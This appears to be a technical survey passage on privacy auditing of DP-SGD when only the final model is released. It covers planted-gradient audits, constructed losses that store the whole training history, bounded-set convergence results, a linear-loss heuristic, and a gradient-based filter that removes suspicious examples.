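Most audits of a final model plant an unusual example, such as an image with the wrong label, and check the model's loss on it. The image's gradient may be shorter than C, and it changes during training in ways the auditor can't see. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) plant gradients directly instead of an image. They fix these gradients before training starts, so the choice can't depend on the hidden models. Each planted gradient has length C and lies along a single coordinate. After training, they measure how far that coordinate has moved from its starting value. They also know which examples are in each batch, so random batches give no protection here.

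They trained 5,000 models per experiment on CIFAR-10 with σ = 4, half of them with the planted gradients. When all 250 steps included a planted gradient, composition gives a bound of μ = √250/4 ≈ 3.95, or ε ≈ 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The audit's lower bound matched this bound on a small convolutional network and on ResNet-18. An audit that used a mislabelled image and its loss gave a much lower bound.

A single coordinate works because ordinary gradients in a large network add little to any one coordinate. If 128 gradients of length C were each spread evenly over ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, together they could add at most about 0.04C to each coordinate. In a network with 68 parameters, a random coordinate did not give a tight result. Cebere and colleagues regained most of the lost tightness by simulating training without noise and picking the coordinate that ordinary gradients moved least.

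The short runs probably helped too. In the one-number example with loss ½(θ − x)² and η = 0.01, the final model after 250 steps still leaks 169 times as much as a single release, compared with 250 times for the transcript. At σ = 4, hiding the intermediate models would lower ε only from 24 to 18.5. Old contributions fade more in a longer run, if the loss curves at all along the chosen coordinate.

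Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models doesn't improve the guarantee for an example used at every step. Their result concerns worst-case gradients, but audits that plant an image instead can also come fairly close to the proved bound. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting parameters, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, chose the ones that made the audit strongest. With a proved ε of 10 and 1,000 training records, their audits of the final model gave ε values of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. These runs did not use random batches.

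### When only some steps use the example

Cebere and colleagues also planted the gradient in every fifth or every 25th step, and lengthened training so that it still appeared 250 times. Composition gives the same ε in each case, because someone with the transcript can ignore the steps in between. However, someone with only the final model can't remove the noise from those steps. If the ordinary gradients don't react to the planted one, the separation is 250/(σ√T). The values in the last column are calculated from this formula and are not audit results.

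| Planted gradient appears in | Steps | ε from composition | ε from the final model, if other gradients don't react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 250 | 24 | 24 |
| Every 5th step | 1,250 | 24 | 8.6 |
| Every 25th step | 6,250 | 24 | 3.3 |

The audits likewise fell below the composed bound, and by more as the gaps grew. But one can't simply count the extra noise as protection in a proof, because the planted gradient moves the model, and the ordinary gradients computed at the new position may carry its effect into later steps.

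To see how far this could go, Cebere and colleagues designed the ordinary gradients as well. Their model has one parameter, and the planted example adds C in the first step only, which makes the parameter more likely to start above C/2. In every later step, all B ordinary gradients in the batch push the parameter away from C/2, up if it is above and down if it is below. Their combined push has size BC and the noise has standard deviation σC, so in large batches the noise rarely carries the parameter back across C/2.

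With batches of 16 and σ from 1 to 8, the final model after 25 steps leaked as much as composition allows for the single use. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this limit is ε = 4.4 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.43 for σ = 8. When the batch was small relative to the noise, the measured ε fell at first and then levelled off above zero. If the ordinary gradients had been constant, ε would have kept falling in proportion to 1/√T.

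Small batches may therefore help, but less than convex losses do, because the model may never completely forget the example. This is a problem for machine unlearning methods that try to delete an example's influence by continuing to train with noise.

### A loss that stores the whole history

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) built a loss for which the final model reveals as much as the transcript, even when training uses the target many times in random batches. The model has one parameter. Its high digits hold the running log-likelihood ratio, which is the best possible summary of the evidence so far, and its low digits hold the latest noisy measurement.

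All ordinary records have the value 0, and the target has the value 1. Let σ = C = η = 1 and suppose, for simplicity, that the target takes part in every step whenever it is in the data. The log-likelihood ratio of a measurement v is then v − ½.

1. The first step leaves a noisy measurement in the parameter, say 1.3.
2. The second step calculates its ratio, 0.8, and multiplies it by 1,000. The ordinary gradients move the parameter to 800, which erases the 1.3. The step also adds a new measurement, say 0.4, so the parameter becomes 800.4.
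3. The third step rounds to the nearest 10 to recover the 800 and takes the remaining 0.4 as the new measurement. Its ratio is −0.1, so the step subtracts 100, erases the 0.4 and adds another measurement, say 0.9. The parameter is now 700.9.
4. After training, the attacker performs the same calculation once more. The last ratio is 0.4, which brings the stored total to 1,100, or a log-likelihood ratio of 1.1.

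The three ratios, 0.8, −0.1 and 0.4, add up to 1.1, the total that an attacker with every intermediate model would use. For random batches, the loss instead stores log(q × likelihood ratio + 1 − q).

Clipping makes the construction harder because no single gradient can move the parameter by 800. The loss therefore divides each change among all the records in the batch, which requires a very large batch. Annamalai used a dataset of ten billion zeros, so at q = 1% a batch contains about 100 million records. Its size varies by only about 0.01%, too little to corrupt the stored digits.

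Annamalai audited the final model at proved values of ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, using 5,000 runs with the target and 5,000 without. The measured ε matched the composed bound both for 100 steps at q = 10% and for 1,024 steps at q = 1%. Some estimates were slightly above the bound because the audit did not account for sampling error.

This rules out any theorem that hiding the intermediate models improves DP-SGD's guarantee for every loss, but hiding them may still help for the losses people use. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary networks, such as those with ReLU neurons and cross-entropy loss, have a property that prevents this kind of storage. The constructed loss would not arise by accident, and it also requires a batch that is large relative to the noise, as Cebere and colleagues point out.

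### Keeping the model in a bounded set

Chien and Li (2025), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove that the final model's leakage stops growing even for losses that are neither convex nor smooth, provided the trainer keeps the model inside a bounded set.

A rough argument shows why the bounded set is enough. However differently two runs have gone, their models are at most the set's diameter D apart before the last step. Clipped gradients can move them at most 2ηC further apart. The last step then adds noise to the model with standard deviation ησC/b, where b is the batch size, and moving the model back into the set is post-processing. So the separation is at most

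μ ≤ (D + 2ηC)·b/(ησC),

and the number of steps does not appear.

The ceiling can be far too high to be useful. With D = C = 1, η = 0.1, b = 100 and σ = 1, it is μ = 1,200. For an example used at every step, composition gives a smaller bound for the first 1.44 million steps, but even that bound guarantees little privacy after nine steps. A more careful analysis can also use the noise from earlier steps, but a theoretical plateau still doesn't guarantee useful privacy in a run of ordinary length.

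This does not conflict with the constructed losses, because confining the parameters to a small enough set would stop both constructions from working. Annamalai's parameter must be able to take large values, and Cebere and colleagues' parameter keeps moving outwards. Cebere and colleagues consider such a restriction unrealistic for large networks, which people normally train without one.

### Pretending that the loss is linear

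Without a useful theorem for ordinary networks, a trainer can at least estimate the leakage. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose to calculate it as if the loss were linear. Gradients then don't depend on the model, so the final model contains a plain sum of contributions and noise. In each of T steps the example takes part with probability q, and in the worst case it always adds a gradient of length C. In units of C, the attacker has to distinguish

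Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T) from N(0, σ²T),

where the binomial term is the number of steps that used the example. Software can compute ε from these two distributions exactly. The result is a real guarantee for linear losses and a heuristic for all others.

If q = 1, the example takes part T times and the heuristic agrees with composition. The two differ most when batches are small and each step has little noise. With q = 1%, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, the example takes part about ten times. In the transcript, each appearance shifts one measurement by two standard deviations, which is enough to stand out. In the final model, the ten appearances together add about 10 to a sum whose noise has a standard deviation of 15.8.

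Steinke and colleagues compared the heuristic with audits of Gemma 2, a language model that they fine-tuned on a set of conversations.

| Batch size | ε from composition | ε from the linear heuristic | ε from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The composed bound more than triples as the batches shrink, while the other two values hardly change. This is expected if σ falls in proportion to the batch size, because q√T/σ then stays the same. Someone looking only at the composed bound would think the smallest batches far riskier, though the models were about equally good at predicting text. The audit values are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, since nobody knows how to design the most revealing example for a language model.

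The image experiments used a CIFAR-10 network with 79% test accuracy and a composed ε of 8. Planted gradients, the strongest attack when the intermediate models are visible, gave values well below the heuristic when the rest of the data were real photographs. Mislabelled images gave higher values because that attack does not rely on intermediate models. When all the other gradients were zero, planted gradients gave values close to the heuristic, except in very short runs. This test used 100,000 simulated runs with the planted gradient and 100,000 without it.

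The weak result for planted gradients does not necessarily contradict the tight audits by Cebere and colleagues, because the setups differed. Cebere and colleagues planted a gradient in every one of 250 steps, while Steinke and colleagues planted one in about 1% or 8% of the steps in much longer runs. Planting gradients in few steps lets noise build up in the final model, and long training gives ordinary gradients more opportunity to disturb the chosen direction.

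The heuristic can also underestimate the leakage. Steinke and colleagues give two kinds of counterexample. The first uses a regulariser, a term in the loss that pulls the parameters towards zero. The regulariser shrinks the noise from earlier steps, but it also shrinks the example's contributions, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Leakage can still rise in an extreme case. Suppose the regulariser is so strong that each step completely erases the previous model, leaving only the last noisy gradient. With q = 1%, σ = 0.5, 1,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, the linear heuristic gives ε of about 3.4, but the last step alone has ε of about 4.3. The example has only a 1% chance of being in that step, but a δ of one in a million is too small to ignore that chance, and if the example is present, it shifts the gradient by two standard deviations of the noise.

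In the second kind, carefully chosen data make the final model encode the whole training path, much as Annamalai's loss does. Neither kind resembles ordinary training. Steinke and colleagues recommend using the heuristic to predict what an audit will find, for instance when choosing the batch size, and as a target for better proofs and attacks. They do not offer it as a replacement for a proved ε.

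### Removing suspicious examples

Since most audits plant an unusual example, a trainer could try to find and remove such examples. Modi and colleagues tested this in August 2026. After each epoch, their version of DP-SGD scores the training examples and drops the highest-scoring ones in each class. The score is usually the size of the largest entry in the example's gradient. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they dropped five images per class in each of 100 epochs, which removed 8.3% and 10% of the training data.

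The filter leaves the proved bound unchanged. An example's score depends only on that example and on the current model, which is already private. Suppose three examples in a class have scores of 5, 4 and 2, and the neighbouring dataset has one more example, with a score of 9. Dropping the highest-scoring example from each leaves scores of 4 and 2 in the first dataset, and 5, 4 and 2 in the second. The datasets still differ in only one example, which is now the one with a score of 5. The next noisy step therefore has its usual guarantee, and the guarantees compose as before.

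Feldman and Zrnic gave every example a separate budget, so each example's removal could depend only on its own gradients. Modi and colleagues claim only the ordinary worst-case bound, which holds whichever single example differs. But their proof requires that the order of the records doesn't affect training, so it doesn't cover DP-FTRL.

In their audits, Modi and colleagues used only the final model from each training run and planted one image at a time. For each audit, they trained 200 models with the image and 200 without, with a proven privacy guarantee of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

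| Planted image | Dataset | Audited ε, no filter | Audited ε, with filter | Test accuracy, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to get a chosen wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 70.8% → 70.1% |
| Altered to get a chosen wrong label | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 | 98.6% → 97.8% |
| Ordinary image, wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 | 71.4% → 70.6% |
| Ordinary image, wrong label | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% → 97.9% |
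| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% → 70.9% |
| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% → 97.9% |

In a few settings with blank or random planted examples, the audited ε was slightly higher with the filter, which Modi and colleagues think may be sampling error. On a dataset of customer purchases, filtering reduced test accuracy from 87.7% to 83.1% at ε = 10, a much larger drop than elsewhere.

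### Low leakage or weak audits?

An audited ε of zero means a particular attack failed to detect a particular example. Modi and colleagues write that their measure is "not a formal security guarantee against all possible privacy attacks". They think either the filtered models leak less than theory predicts, or current audits miss some leakage and researchers need better ones.

Some of their further tests favour the first explanation. They tried to design an image that would escape the filter and still be easy to detect. The best attempts delayed its removal from about the sixth epoch to the 17th, on average, but never to the end of training. The redesigned image was also less revealing than the original, with an audited ε of 1.96 instead of 2.45 without the filter, and 0 instead of 0.65 with it. However, the search was limited because it estimated how detectable an image would be from the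 untrained model's loss. Working backwards through the whole of training would have taken too much computation.

They also compared the filter with HAMP, an older defence that hides the model's confidence in its answers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack that uses only predicted labels identified 28.5% of planted members under HAMP and 0.95% under the filter. The filter's rate is still more than nine times what guessing would achieve. Both models were trained without DP-SGD's noise, so removing the examples must account for most of the difference.

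Stronger attackers got past the filter. Modi and colleagues first let an attacker insert gradients directly and observe a practice run. The attacker added 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to stay below the removal threshold throughout training, and the audited ε was 27.26 with or without the filter. This doesn't violate the proved ε of 10, which covers a single example, because the audit detects all 500 copies together.

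In another attack, the filter increased the leakage. The attacker planted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, which cancel because 500 × 1 = 600 × 5/6. The filter removed the larger gradients and left the smaller ones with nothing to cancel them, which raised the audited ε for the whole group from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this when they planted inputs instead of gradients. They couldn't control the size of an input's gradient from one epoch to the next, and the filter consistently removed only about 1% of the planted inputs.

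The audits also focus on examples the filter finds easily. An example whose gradient is long but spread evenly over millions of parameters has no large entry, so it might stay in training and contribute the full length C at every step. It is unknown whether any real image behaves like this. Until someone proves that none can, the guarantee for the filtered models remains ε = 10, and the values near zero apply only to the attacks tested.
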